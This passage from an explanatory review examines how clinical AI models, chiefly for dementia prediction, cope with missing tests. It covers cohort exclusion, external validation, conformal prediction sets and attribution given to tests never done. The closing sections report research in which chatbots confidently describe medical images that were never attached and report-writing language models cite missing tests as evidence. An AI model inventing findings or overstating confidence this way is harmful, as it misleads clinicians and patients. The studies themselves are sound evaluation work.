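The rows are not strictly comparable, because the 2014 reviewers assumed that researchers had used only complete records unless they indicated otherwise, while the later reviewers counted only stated methods. The 2014 assumption is reasonable, since common statistical software drops incomplete records by default. Researchers in the last two rows may therefore have excluded incomplete records much more often than the table shows.

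Studies can also exclude people with incomplete records before counting participants. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (2022) found that 30 of 62 cancer studies used only complete records, and that 26 of those 30 required complete data for entry. Twelve studies reported the share of people this removed, which ranged from 0.5% to 58%, with a median of 11%. None of the 62 studies reported its assumptions about why data were missing.

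Dementia research has the same problem. Vermeulen and colleagues reviewed 62 models that predict dementia in people with mild cognitive impairment, 55 of which used ADNI. They rated every model's analysis at high risk of bias, mostly because too few people developed dementia for the number of inputs considered. When they rated the choice of participants at high risk, a frequent reason was that the study included only people with complete data. Only nine models had any reported measure of calibration, so for most models readers couldn't detect the errors in average risk that excluding incomplete records can cause.

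*A critical review and classification of dementia risk assessment tools* (2025) rated 41 of 49 studies at high risk of bias, and lists excluding participants and handling missing data poorly among the common causes. Yu, Mulholland and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 66 studies of AI that combines several kinds of data. Of these, 56 reported too little about testing intervals and how participants moved through the study for a reader to reconstruct a table like the one for Kamalov's cohort.

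### What the guidelines ask for

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) is a 27-item reporting checklist for papers that develop or test prediction models. Its items cover how representative the data are, who was eligible, how researchers handled missing data, why they omitted any, and how many people passed through each stage of the study. It does not prescribe a method, so researchers who discard 80% of a cohort can still comply if they explain this clearly.

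Vermeulen and colleagues used PROBAST, a tool for judging methods. Reviewers use it to check whether the analysis included everyone enrolled and whether the researchers handled missing data appropriately. Its successor for machine learning, PROBAST+AI, has separate sets of questions for developing a model and for evaluating it. That separation is useful because Choe's results show that excluding incomplete records can be nearly harmless in training and still change the test score a lot. Reviewers have started to apply the new tool to research on cognitive decline, including ten models in *Electroencephalography in Subjective Cognitive Decline and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026).

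*Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies* (2014), an older checklist for reviewers, takes the firmer position that deleting incomplete records gives invalid performance figures in both model development and validation unless the people excluded are a random subset, which they seldom are.

### Declining to give a result

A model that requires every test can't give most patients a result. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 people like those in Choe's cohort, of whom 225 will progress to Alzheimer's disease within two years. A model that accepted only complete records would give results for 205 people. If 46 of them were going to progress and the model found 82% of these, as Choe's combined model did, it would identify 38 of the 225. The cognitive model could give results for 993 people and would identify about 190.

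A model can also look better than it is when it makes no prediction for some patients. Tam's 2019 model, one of the 62 that Vermeulen and colleagues reviewed, was 85.1% accurate among people whose predictions were labelled highly confident. If a model with that accuracy made predictions for only 60% of patients, 51% of all patients would get a correct prediction. Comparing such a model with one that makes predictions for everyone requires knowing the share of patients left without a prediction.

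Excluding incomplete records can still be reasonable. It is simple, because developers don't need a rule for filling gaps and the model always receives the same inputs. It also does little harm when few records are incomplete. Kamalov lost 11 of 774 people by requiring cognitive scores, and Fürböck and colleagues found that balanced accuracy fell by 0.02 when a quarter of the records were incomplete.

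Exclusion is also consistent if developers apply it at every stage. In the invented hospital from the theory discussion, the complete-case model was right about tested patients and went wrong only for untested patients, when the average was filled in for their missing result. Refusing to answer for untested patients would be safer than filling in the average. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that models that generate substitutes for missing tests can rely on them too confidently and give misleading estimates of their own uncertainty.

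However, the doctor still has to make a decision when a model refuses to give an estimate. The woman at the memory clinic would need an amyloid PET scan, a lumbar puncture and a genotype before a complete-records model gave her any estimate. The Spanish survey found that the scan alone could take months to arrange. It would often make little difference to the estimate, because restoring PET data usually changed Kamalov's predictions by less than 0.10.

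Refusing to give a result is easier to justify when the missing test would answer the question directly. An and Jang's model predicted amyloid much less accurately without spinal fluid results and APOE genotype, so it is reasonable for software that advises on amyloid-targeting drugs to withhold a result until the patient has had a biomarker test. To estimate the woman's risk of dementia, her neurologist could use a model that needs only her cognitive scores and MRI.

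## Performance where data are missing naturally

A neurologist needs to know how well a model works on patients who never had the missing tests. Removing test results from complete records can't show this, so researchers also evaluate models on outside cohorts with less data and on hospital records that are already incomplete.

### The Boston University model on outside cohorts

The dementia transformer built by Xue and colleagues performed well when they hid test results in NACC patients' records. They also tested it on ADNI and the Framingham Heart Study, neither of which was used to train it. Compared with NACC, which supplied most of the training data, ADNI lacked about 69% of the features and Framingham 94%. If NACC had all 391 features, ADNI would have about 120 of them and Framingham about 23.

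| | ADNI | Framingham |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 2,404 | 1,651 |
| Features missing, compared with NACC | About 69% | 94% |
| Share with dementia | 17% | 50% |
| Average age, normal cognition | 72.7 | 74.9 |
| Average age, mild impairment | 72.8 | 79.9 |
| Average age, Alzheimer's disease | 75.0 | 83.0 |
| Weighted AUROC | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Weighted precision-recall area | 0.86 | 0.53 |

The weighted scores average the results for normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia, with more weight on the more common labels. ADNI's AUROC is close to the 0.94 for all test patients combined, so losing two-thirds of the features did little harm there. But the number of missing features is a poor measure of the information lost. Memory tests, the Mini-Mental State Examination and MRI scans are among the inputs that influence the model most, and ADNI still had all three. The researchers included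 only ADNI participants with an MRI scan near the date of their diagnosis.

The Framingham result is much worse. Random guessing would give a precision-recall area of about 0.37 in Framingham and 0.38 in ADNI, so the different mix of diagnoses doesn't explain the lower area in Framingham. Missing features probably explain some of the drop, but Framingham also differs from the training cohorts in three other ways.

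The Framingham Heart Study is a community study that began in 1948, mainly to investigate heart disease, whereas the model was trained mostly on people who attended research clinics for memory disorders. Framingham participants were also older, with those who had mild impairment averaging 79.9 years, compared with 73.7 in NACC. Brain volume and test scores decline with age even in healthy people, so a model trained on younger patients may misjudge what is normal at 80.

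Third, a panel of experts at Framingham reviewed each case and assigned the label. The model's predicted probability of dementia did not differ significantly between people the panel labeled normal and people it labeled impaired. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the limited features, and say the community setting and the panel's rating method probably contributed. If the panel's threshold for impairment differed from that of NACC's clinicians, the model would lose accuracy even with complete data.

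On the other hand, dementia was more severe in Framingham, which should have made the task easier because moderate dementia is usually easier to recognise than mild dementia. Framingham participants with Alzheimer's disease averaged about 2 on a scale where 2 means moderate dementia, compared with 0.8 in ADNI.

The earlier comparison with CatBoost also suggests that the change of cohort matters. With the same features, CatBoost matched the transformer on NACC patients but fell behind it on the two outside cohorts, most likely because the patients were different.

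Xue and colleagues suggest that a general practitioner could run the model on clinical observations and cognitive test results, and that a memory clinic could add scans and longer tests later. Framingham's short records resemble a general practitioner's more than ADNI's do, so 0.68 is the more relevant score for that first step, even if part of the drop is specific to Framingham.

### Predicting amyloid and tau without a PET scan

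The same group later trained a version of the model to estimate whether a PET scan would show amyloid or tau (Jasodanand, Kowshik and colleagues, 2025, *AI-driven fusion of neurological work-up for assessment of biological Alzheimer’s disease*). They used data from 12,185 people in seven cohorts and kept the original model's random feature masking.

The test set had 1,833 people: 1,404 from ADNI, 282 from the Harvard Aging Brain Study and 147 from NACC. ADNI had 54% fewer features than the NACC test group, and the Harvard study had 72% fewer. The model received no spinal fluid results in testing. Its AUROC was 0.79 for amyloid and 0.84 for tau.

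Jasodanand and colleagues conclude that the model stayed accurate despite these gaps. However, they combine ADNI and the Harvard study into one external test set, and ADNI supplies 83% of it. The combined score therefore can't show whether the model was less accurate on the shorter Harvard records.

They also measured how accuracy changed as they added data in the order in which a neurologist would usually collect them.

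| Data available to the model | AUROC, amyloid | AUROC, tau |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and medical history | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| + neurological and physical examination | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| + MRI | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| + Functional Activities Questionnaire | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| + memory and thinking tests | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| + Clinical Dementia Rating | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| + amyloid blood test | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| + APOE genotype | 0.79 | 0.84 |

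The woman at the memory clinic has an MRI scan and cognitive scores but no genotype, so the amyloid score that applies to her is about 0.74. This fits the earlier result from An and Jang, whose model predicted amyloid much less accurately without spinal fluid results and genotype.

The blood test added nothing, but blood tests may still be informative. Only 255 people in the training data had blood biomarker results, so the model had little chance to learn how to use them. Natural gaps in the evaluation data can also hide a test's value, because removing a test changes the predictions only for people who had it. If few people had it, the average score hardly changes, however useful the test was to them.

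In this comparison, a transformer that accepts missing inputs was not clearly better than CatBoost, a standard decision-tree model with its own way of handling missing values. CatBoost had an AUROC of 0.81 for amyloid and 0.83 for tau. For tau, the transformer had a higher area under the precision-recall curve (0.60, against 0.53), so it may be better at finding the less common positive cases. CatBoost also needed a separate model for each outcome.

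The researchers propose using the model to decide who can skip a PET scan. At their threshold, it labelled about 779 people amyloid-negative. They count the 587 who had no amyloid as scans saved, but the other 192 did have amyloid. A clinic that followed the model would skip scans for those 192, missing 23% of the people with amyloid. For tau, it would miss 53 of the 162 people who had it, or 33%.

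The model was also less accurate for people without symptoms. Among 835 cognitively normal people from ADNI and the Harvard study, those with amyloid tended to get higher predictions. The difference was highly statistically significant, but the published test statistic corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65. *Physical activity in preclinical Alzheimer disease* notes that the model's cohorts and available features differ from those of a community sample of cognitively normal adults.

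Everyone in the test set had had an amyloid PET scan, because the researchers needed the result to check the prediction. The model is meant for people who have not had one. Research studies scan many participants by protocol, which reduces the selection bias, but the results may not apply to patients whose doctors saw no reason to order a scan.

### Hospital records

In ADNI, Framingham and the Harvard study, most gaps reflect what a study chose to collect, so people in the same cohort tend to lack the same features. In hospitals, staff make many of these choices separately for each patient. Liang and colleagues studied this in 20,000 adults from MIMIC-IV who left hospital alive after their first recorded admission. Their model was for prognosis, predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, need intensive care within 90 days or die within 90 days.

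All the patients had structured data, such as laboratory results, diagnoses and medications. About 65% had a discharge summary, 64% had radiology reports and 7% had a usable chest X-ray. The table shows the five common combinations of these data, and only 74 patients had any other combination.

| Data in the record | Patients | Readmitted within 30 days | AUROC for readmission | Patients in the test set |
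|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data only | 4,734 | 13.4% | 0.723 | 928 |
| Structured data and radiology reports | 2,222 | 8.7% | 0.820 | 466 |
| Structured data and discharge summary | 2,468 | 12.7% | 0.665 | 499 |
| Structured data, reports and summary | 9,209 | 14.4% | 0.809 | 1,836 |
| All four, including chest X-ray | 1,293 | 20.7% | 0.822 | 254 |

Patients with radiology reports as well as structured data had a lower readmission rate than patients with structured data alone, but patients with all four kinds of data had the highest rate. Having more data therefore doesn't simply mean that a patient is sicker. The need for intensive care rose more steadily with the amount of data, from 1.4% of patients with structured data only to 7.1% of those with all four kinds.

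The AUROC was 0.665 for patients with a discharge summary and structured data, and 0.723 for patients with structured data alone. Because the two scores come from different patients, the lower one doesn't show that the summaries made performance worse.

Liang and colleagues compared their method with two simple ways of filling in missing data. The last row of the table shows the score of a model that gives every patient the average risk.

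| Method | Readmission: AUROC | Readmission: Brier score | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 0.773 | 0.100 | 0.868 | 0.028 |
| Zeros with masking | 0.706 | 0.113 | 0.788 | 0.036 |
| Mean imputation | 0.680 | 0.117 | 0.765 | 0.038 |
| Average risk for everyone | 0.500 | About 0.119 | 0.500 | About 0.033 |

The new method clearly outperformed the two simple methods, but those are weak baselines. Both had worse Brier scores for intensive care than a model that gave everyone the same risk, so their probabilities must have been badly calibrated. The strongest of 13 published methods came closer to the new method, with an AUROC of 0.741 for readmission and 0.845 for intensive care.

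### Learning habits instead of disease

A model can use the pattern of missing data as evidence, as the indicator models discussed earlier do. In MIMIC-IV, a model that ranked patients only by the event rate among patients with the same kinds of data available, without using test results, diagnosis or age, would have an AUROC of about 0.55 for readmission and 0.64 for intensive care. These estimates are calculated from the published counts.

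Liang and colleagues use this evidence deliberately. Their network receives the pattern as an input, which raised the AUROC for readmission from 0.706 to 0.735. After training, a further step corrects the predictions for each pattern:

1. Run the model on patients kept out of its training.
2. For each pattern, calculate the average difference between the outcomes and the predictions.
3. If the difference is large enough, add it to the prediction of every future patient with that pattern.

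In an invented example, the model underestimates risk by 8 percentage points for patients with only structured data, so a prediction of 30% is corrected to 38%.

Adding a fixed amount to the score of every patient with the same pattern of missing data, followed by a final calibration, raised the AUROC for readmission from 0.758 to 0.773. The added amount doesn't change the order of patients who share a pattern, and the calibration doesn't change the order of any patients. The gain must therefore come from changing how patients with different patterns rank against each other, and it depends on the link between record-keeping and outcomes staying the same.

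Part of that link comes from how the database was assembled, not from illness. The chest X-rays in MIMIC-IV come from a linked database that covers patients X-rayed in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, while the cohort includes admissions from 2008 to 2019, so a patient may lack an X-ray because she came to hospital in 2018. Many of the missing discharge summaries probably have a similar cause, since hospitals normally write one for every patient they discharge. A model that learned from these gaps would have learned about the database, which would be no use in a working hospital.

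The timing of notes can cause a similar error. Liang and colleagues count a discharge summary as available if staff filed it up to 24 hours after the patient left. If a hospital ran the model at discharge, some of these summaries would not exist yet. A patient with radiology reports and a late summary would be grouped with patients who have radiology reports but no summary, whose readmission rate is 8.7%, although she belongs with those who have both, whose rate is 14.4%.

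A change in how often the hospital orders scans would have a wider effect. Suppose the hospital starts scanning every patient, so that everyone with only structured data now has a radiology report too, and suppose the scans don't change anyone's care. The 4,734 patients in the first row of the table of patterns would join the 2,222 in the second. The readmission rate in the combined group would be 827 out of 6,956, or 11.9%, but a model that relied on the old pattern would still predict 8.7%. For the patients who moved, the predicted risk would drop from 13.4% to 8.7% on the day the policy changed, although their health was the same.

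The same thing could happen in dementia. In Choe's ADNI data, people without an amyloid PET scan progressed to Alzheimer's disease more often than people with one. A model that learned this difference might raise its estimate of the woman's risk because she had no scan, even though the reason could be that the clinic has no scanner.

Zhu and colleagues, who treat such signals as a bias, measured how uncertain a MIMIC-IV patient's outcome remains once the pattern of missing data is known. A score of 0 means the pattern fully determines the outcome. About 29% of survivors had patterns that scored below 0.2. This figure is only a rough guide to the size of the bias, because deaths are rare and a pattern can score low just because nearly all patients survive.

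Zhu and colleagues report that their method, which removes the influence of the pattern of missing data, improved the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 5% for readmission, whereas Liang and colleagues report gains from using the pattern. These results look contradictory, since the best prediction in an unchanged hospital should use the pattern. The gain Zhu and colleagues report may come from another part of their method, a second network branch that separates stable features from misleading ones.

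The best test is to train a model in one hospital and use it in another that orders tests differently, which Liang and colleagues leave to future work. They repeated their experiment on eICU, a database of intensive care patients from 208 US hospitals, where their model's AUROC for readmission was 0.819, compared with 0.801 for the best competing model. But a result on data from many hospitals doesn't show how a model would perform in a hospital it has never seen. They warn that a shift in patterns between health systems could reduce performance.

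### Evidence from clinical use

All the results above come from records that already existed when the researchers ran their models, as does Xue and colleagues' comparison with doctors. In that comparison, twelve neurologists rated 100 NACC cases, and the researchers averaged each neurologist's confidence score with the model's probability. The combined scores had an AUROC 26% higher, on average, than the neurologists' scores alone.

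This doesn't show how doctors would use the model, because the researchers did the averaging themselves and no neurologist changed a diagnosis after seeing its output. The neurologists also had detailed records, including medical history, cognitive tests, functional assessments and, where possible, several types of MRI scan. The comparison therefore gives little indication of how much the model would help a doctor whose patient has had few tests. Xue and colleagues call for clinical trials and for prospective studies, which enrol patients first and then observe what happens. Jasodanand and colleagues also call for prospective studies.

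The evidence for other brain-imaging AI has similar gaps. Omarov (2026), in *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis*, reviewed 123 studies published between January 2020 and June 2026 and concluded that they did not show the technology was ready for clinical use. Omarov calls for independent tests at several centres and prospective evaluation in clinical workflows. One person selected and assessed all the studies, so nobody has independently checked those judgements.

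Stroke care is further ahead than dementia care in that there is randomised research, cited by Omarov, on whether automated alerts change how quickly patients get treatment. A similar study in dementia could randomise clinics to use a model or not, and measure whether patients get a correct diagnosis sooner.

To be useful for patients with missing tests, such a study would also have to record which tests each patient had when the doctor consulted the model. It would need to follow up all patients, including those the model classified as low-risk, and report AUROC and calibration for each common pattern of missing tests. A clinic choosing a product needs to know which inputs the software requires and how accurate it is without the optional ones. The most useful figure for the woman's neurologist would be the accuracy among patients who had only cognitive tests and an MRI scan.

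## What systems report about the data they lack

Even a model that predicts well when a test is missing can mislead the doctor who reads its output. It may report the same confidence as it would for a fully tested patient, attribute its prediction to a scan the patient never had, or give bad advice about which test to order next.

### Sets of diagnoses with a guaranteed hit rate

A model can express uncertainty by giving a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the correct diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any finished model:

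1. Run the model on 99 patients with known diagnoses who were not in its training data.
2. Give each patient a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 90th as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.85, for example, the set includes every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a patient 10% for normal cognition, 62% for mild impairment and 28% for Alzheimer's disease, the set contains mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease.

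The guarantee holds if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, because her score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being low enough for her set to include the correct diagnosis. An inaccurate model still reaches 90% by giving larger sets.

But the 90% is an average over all patients. If half of a clinic's patients had a PET scan, a single threshold could produce sets that contain the correct diagnosis for 98% of the patients with a scan and only 82% of those without one. Setting a separate threshold for each pattern of missing data fixes this.

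*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) compared the two approaches on three non-clinical datasets, using the same base network. One dataset pairs images of digits with recordings of spoken digits, and the other two contain text, audio and video labelled for sentiment or humour. The target was 90%.

| Data | Thresholds | Correct, all modalities | Correct, some missing | Average set size |
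|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (10 labels) | One for everyone | 89.3% | 66.7% | 1.79 |
| | One per pattern | 89.3% | 88.9% | 5.65 |
| Sentiment (7 labels) | One for everyone | 87.9% | 94.3% | 4.55 |
| | One per pattern | 88.6% | 89.6% | 4.72 |
| Humour (2 labels) | One for everyone | 90.2% | 95.1% | 1.83 |
| | One per pattern | 90.7% | 90.1% | 1.72 |

The single threshold gave sets that were too small for incomplete digit records and larger than necessary for incomplete sentiment and humour records. Across all digit records, 74% of the sets contained the correct answer. A threshold set on the same mix of missing-data patterns as the test data would have raised this to about 90%, so the threshold was probably set mainly on complete records. A clinic would have the same problem if a developer set the threshold on a research cohort in which everyone had every test.

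Separate thresholds kept the hit rate close to the target for every pattern, from 88.1% to 90.7% in the sentiment data and from 87.7% to 92.2% in the humour data. But the sets were often too large to be useful. The digit sets contained more than half of the ten digits on average. The humour sets contained an average of 1.72 answers, so at least 72% of them included both "funny" and "not funny". For a yes-or-no question such as whether a patient will develop dementia, a doctor can learn from a set with both answers only that the model couldn't rule either one out. Moayedikia reports set sizes as averages over all patterns, so it is unclear how much losing any particular modality enlarges the sets.

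Separate thresholds also need a lot of data. Moayedikia estimates that a stable threshold takes about 100 labelled cases per pattern. The 16 patterns in Kamalov's dementia data would therefore need about 1,600 people, but the whole selection had 763. Moayedikia suggests pooling similar patterns, which weakens the guarantee. Developers could also create enough cases by hiding some test results in complete records, but the guarantee would then cover only patients who resemble those with complete records.

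### Credit for tests that nobody did

Many tools explain a prediction by showing how much each modality raised or lowered it. They often use Shapley values to divide the difference between the patient's prediction and a reference prediction among the modalities. Kamalov calls credit for a modality that was never observed phantom attribution, and measures it as a share of the total:

phantom share = Σ |φ_k| over missing modalities / Σ |φ_k| over all modalities

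Here φ_k is the contribution of modality k, and the bars denote its absolute value. Suppose the reference risk is 30% and the model predicts 42% for the woman at the memory clinic.

| Modality | Contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cognition | +12 |
| MRI | +6 |
| Demographics | −2 |
| Amyloid PET (missing) | −5 |
| Spinal fluid (missing) | +2 |
| Genotype (missing) | −1 |

The contributions add up to the 12-point difference. Their absolute values total 28 points, and missing tests account for 8 of those, so the phantom share is 8/28, or 29%. A doctor who saw PET lowering the risk by 5 points might conclude that the woman had had a negative scan.

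Kamalov measured the phantom share for all five missing-data strategies, using two reference points. One is the model's prediction for an imaginary patient with average values for every variable. The other is the model's average prediction over a sample of real training patients.

| Strategy | Phantom share, average-patient reference | Phantom share, real-patients reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 0% | 17.8% |
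| Multiple imputation | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Indicator | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Placeholder | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Dropped token | 19.0% | 13.1% |

Mean imputation scores zero in the first column because it fills in a missing value with the average, which is also the reference value. Replacing the imputed value with the reference value changes nothing, so the missing modality gets no credit, however the model behaves.

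The second reference removes this coincidence. Suppose three training patients have amyloid levels of 0, 10 and 80, and a model that uses only amyloid gives them risks of 10%, 12% and 50%. Their average risk is 24%. Their average amyloid level is 30, and the model predicts a risk of 20% at that level. If an untested patient's missing level is filled in with this average, amyloid contributes 20 − 24 = −4 percentage points, even though the patient had no scan.

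With the real-patients reference, the phantom share averaged 12% to 23% depending on the strategy. It was 5% to 10% with one modality missing and 28% to 45% with all four missing. When only one modality was missing, phantom credit was highest for PET and lowest for genotype.

Kamalov expected little phantom credit from the placeholder and the dropped token, the two strategies that don't fill in test values, but neither did significantly better than the indicator. With both, the model's prediction still shifts when a modality is absent, and the calculation assigns that shift to the absent modality. Kamalov suggests that some of this credit may be legitimate, because an absence can itself be informative. That probably explains little here, since the models were trained on complete records, with tests hidden at random or not at all. A cleaner method would divide the credit only among the modalities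 for which the patient has data.

### Written reports

Some systems pass these contributions to a language model, which turns them into prose for the doctor. Kamalov asked four language models for reports of up to 200 words. Three were small open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which anyone can download and run. The fourth was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much more capable commercial model. Each model wrote reports on 40 people under every combination of 16 patterns of available data, five missing-data strategies and four sets of instructions, for a total of 51,200 reports across the four models.

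- Unprompted: the model received the prediction, the contributions and a list of the observed modalities, but no statement of what was missing.
- Tests named: the prompt also listed the missing tests and told the model to mention them.
- Template: the model filled in fixed fields, including one for missing tests and one for the expected effect of obtaining each.
- Checked: software checked the claims in the template and returned any errors for correction, up to three times.

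| Instructions | Missing tests acknowledged, open-weight | Missing tests acknowledged, Sonnet 5.5 | Claims citing a missing test as evidence, open-weight | Claims citing a missing test as evidence, Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 48% | 90% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Tests named | 88% | 88% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Template | 85% | 95% | 0.16% | 0.14% |
| Checked | 84% | 95% | 0.23% | 0% |

Naming the missing tests in the prompt helped the open-weight models a lot, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually mentioned those tests without being told. The rates for citing missing tests as evidence look small because they are per claim, and each report contains many claims. A stronger language model judged a sample of the reports that open-weight models wrote without this prompting, and found that 17.5% cited missing tests as evidence.

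Among the open-weight models, the largest acknowledged missing tests most often when unprompted. It also cited missing tests as evidence most often, in 4.4% of claims compared with 0.6% for the smallest model, because its reports were more specific and named more tests.

Telling a model to list missing tests can also lead it to list tests that were done. The open-weight models did this in 3% of reports on people who had every test. It never happened with the template, which allows "none" in its field for missing tests.

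Other errors concerned the data that patients did have. In 50 reports from open-weight models, with annotations confirmed by a physician, 27 misstated a fact about the patient or whether a result raised or lowered the risk. Kamalov's rule-based checker found none of these errors, so Kamalov switched to language models as judges. By their count, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made two such errors in 4,228 claims.

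Sonnet 5.5 did worse at expressing confidence. When the prompt named the missing tests, it tended to express more confidence the less certain the prediction model was (correlation +0.75). With the template, it correctly tended to express less confidence when the prediction model was less certain (−0.53). The open-weight models did this under all four sets of instructions.

Phantom attribution in the prediction model also carried over into the open-weight models' written reports. Kamalov reports that each unit of phantom share doubled the odds that a claim cited a missing test, but one unit is the whole range from 0% to 100%. Going from the best strategy (12%) to the worst (23%) would raise the odds by about 8%, while each additional missing test multiplied them by 2.4. A better missing-data strategy would therefore help the reports much less than naming the missing tests would.

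### Would another test change the result?

The most useful part of such a report may be which test to order next. Kamalov checked these statements against the earlier experiment that restored hidden tests one at a time. A claim that a test would matter counted as correct if restoring the test changed the predicted risk by at least 0.10, and a claim that it would not matter counted as correct if the change was smaller.

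| Instructions | Correct claims, open-weight | Correct claims, Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 39% | 17% |
| Tests named | 27% | 6% |
| Template | 41% | 82% |
| Checked | 69% | 99.9% |

The first two rows rest on only 149 to 334 claims each, because the models seldom addressed the subject unless the template required it. The models were also guessing, since nothing in their input showed how a new result would affect the prediction.

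Claude Sonnet 5.5's claims were right 82% of the time, but always writing "this test would not change the result" would have been right about 83% of the time, since restoring a test moved the risk by 0.10 or more in 17% of the cases its claims covered. For the open-weight models, the same sentence would have been right about 74% of the time, compared with 69% for their own claims even after checking.

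The open-weight models and Sonnet 5.5 both erred mostly towards recommending missing tests that would not have changed the prediction. The open-weight models predicted a change in 71% of their claims, and one occurred in 26% of cases. Sonnet 5.5 predicted a change in 24% of its claims, and one occurred in 17%. It predicted a change that didn't happen about five times as often as it missed one that did. These published counts don't support Kamalov's conclusion that the two kinds of model erred in opposite directions, with the open-weight models overstating the value of missing tests and Sonnet 5.5 understating it.

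The checking step can't work the same way in a clinic, because the software confirmed each claim with the patient's real test result, which a doctor deciding whether to order the test doesn't have yet. Kamalov suggests running the model on hypothetical values instead. In an earlier example, the woman had a 60% chance of a positive PET scan, and her estimated risk of dementia was 50% with a positive scan, 10% with a negative one and 34% without a scan. Software could calculate that a positive scan would raise her estimated risk by 16 percentage points and a negative one would lower it by 24, and pass these figures to the language model.

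The 0.10 cut-off doesn't show whether a test would change her care. If the clinic refers everyone with a risk above 30%, she would be referred without a scan or after a positive one. Only a negative scan, which has a 40% chance, would change the decision. At a clinic that refers everyone with a risk above 5%, the scan could not affect her referral.

### General-purpose models without the image

Doctors and patients also ask general-purpose chatbots medical questions, using text and images. A question about a scan may arrive without the scan, for example because an upload failed. The safe response is to point out that the image is missing.

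Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from multiple-choice questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions. Many of the questions could therefore be answered from the text alone.

The researchers also selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Without it, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 got 37% to 38% right, compared with 62% to 67% with the image and 20% for random guessing. The older GPT-4o got 3.4% because it usually refused to answer. The prompt told models to reply only with their chosen option, which discourages them from pointing out that the image is missing. But when the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", accuracy rose by 5 to 8 percentage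 points, so the models treated "Unknown" as one more option to eliminate.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, allowed open-ended replies to 200 questions about images, such as which type of fracture an X-ray showed, but attached no images. Versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 described the nonexistent image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models gave such descriptions 90% to 100% of the time.

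Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times each about a missing chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, pathology slide and photograph of a mole. Its invented findings were sometimes normal but more often showed disease, and heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers were among the frequent answers. The prompt stated that one image was attached, so the test resembles a failed upload more than a forgotten one. They also found that the companies' chat apps detected a missing image more often than the same models did through a programming interface, which is how hospital software would normally use them.

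A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks when the images were missing. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading models that had access to the X-rays and beat radiologists by more than 10%. The wording of the questions must have given away many of the answers.

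Newer models have not been consistently better at reporting missing data. GPT-5 answered questions that GPT-4o had declined, and Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model could invent images more often than its predecessors, though the newest models they tested date from late 2025.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It removed text instead of images, deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. One independent clinician judged that 52% of a sample of 50 replies handled the missing information appropriately, and another judged that 70% did. Four AI judges gave figures from 66% to 84%, so AI judges may rate models as safer than clinicians would. The test was also imperfect, because 14 of the 33 different shortened messages behind the sampled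 replies could still be answered, and 24 stopped in the middle of a word, which could signal that text was missing.

Training helps to explain why models answer without the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, point out that training examples normally include the right image, so nothing rewards a model for declining. They also prove that the advantage of using the image can be small:

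lowest error without the image − lowest error with it = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image V gives about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose 90% of the training images paired with the question "Is there a fracture?" show one. A model that ignores the images and always gives "yes" a probability of 90% has an average log loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip and 0 for a perfect reader. The model therefore removes about half of the coin flip's loss without using the images.

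*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model asked about a missing image may sometimes answer from patterns in the text and sometimes form an internal representation of the image. If so, removing giveaway wording from the training questions would address only the first process. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, based on signals inside two open models.

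Models can also ignore an image they did receive. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that in 38% to 43% of responses, the models it tested made claims about what a medical image showed but gave the same answer whatever image they received. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports that several models described detailed findings on a blank placeholder that had replaced a heart tracing. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports the same problem in a subtler form, using real images from which editors had removed the lesion that the question was about.

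Hospital software could catch the simplest failures by confirming that an image file has arrived before sending the question to the model. As a further check, Asadi and colleagues recommend running the question with and without the image and distrusting any answer that stays the same. Such an answer may still be correct, but the image made no difference to it.

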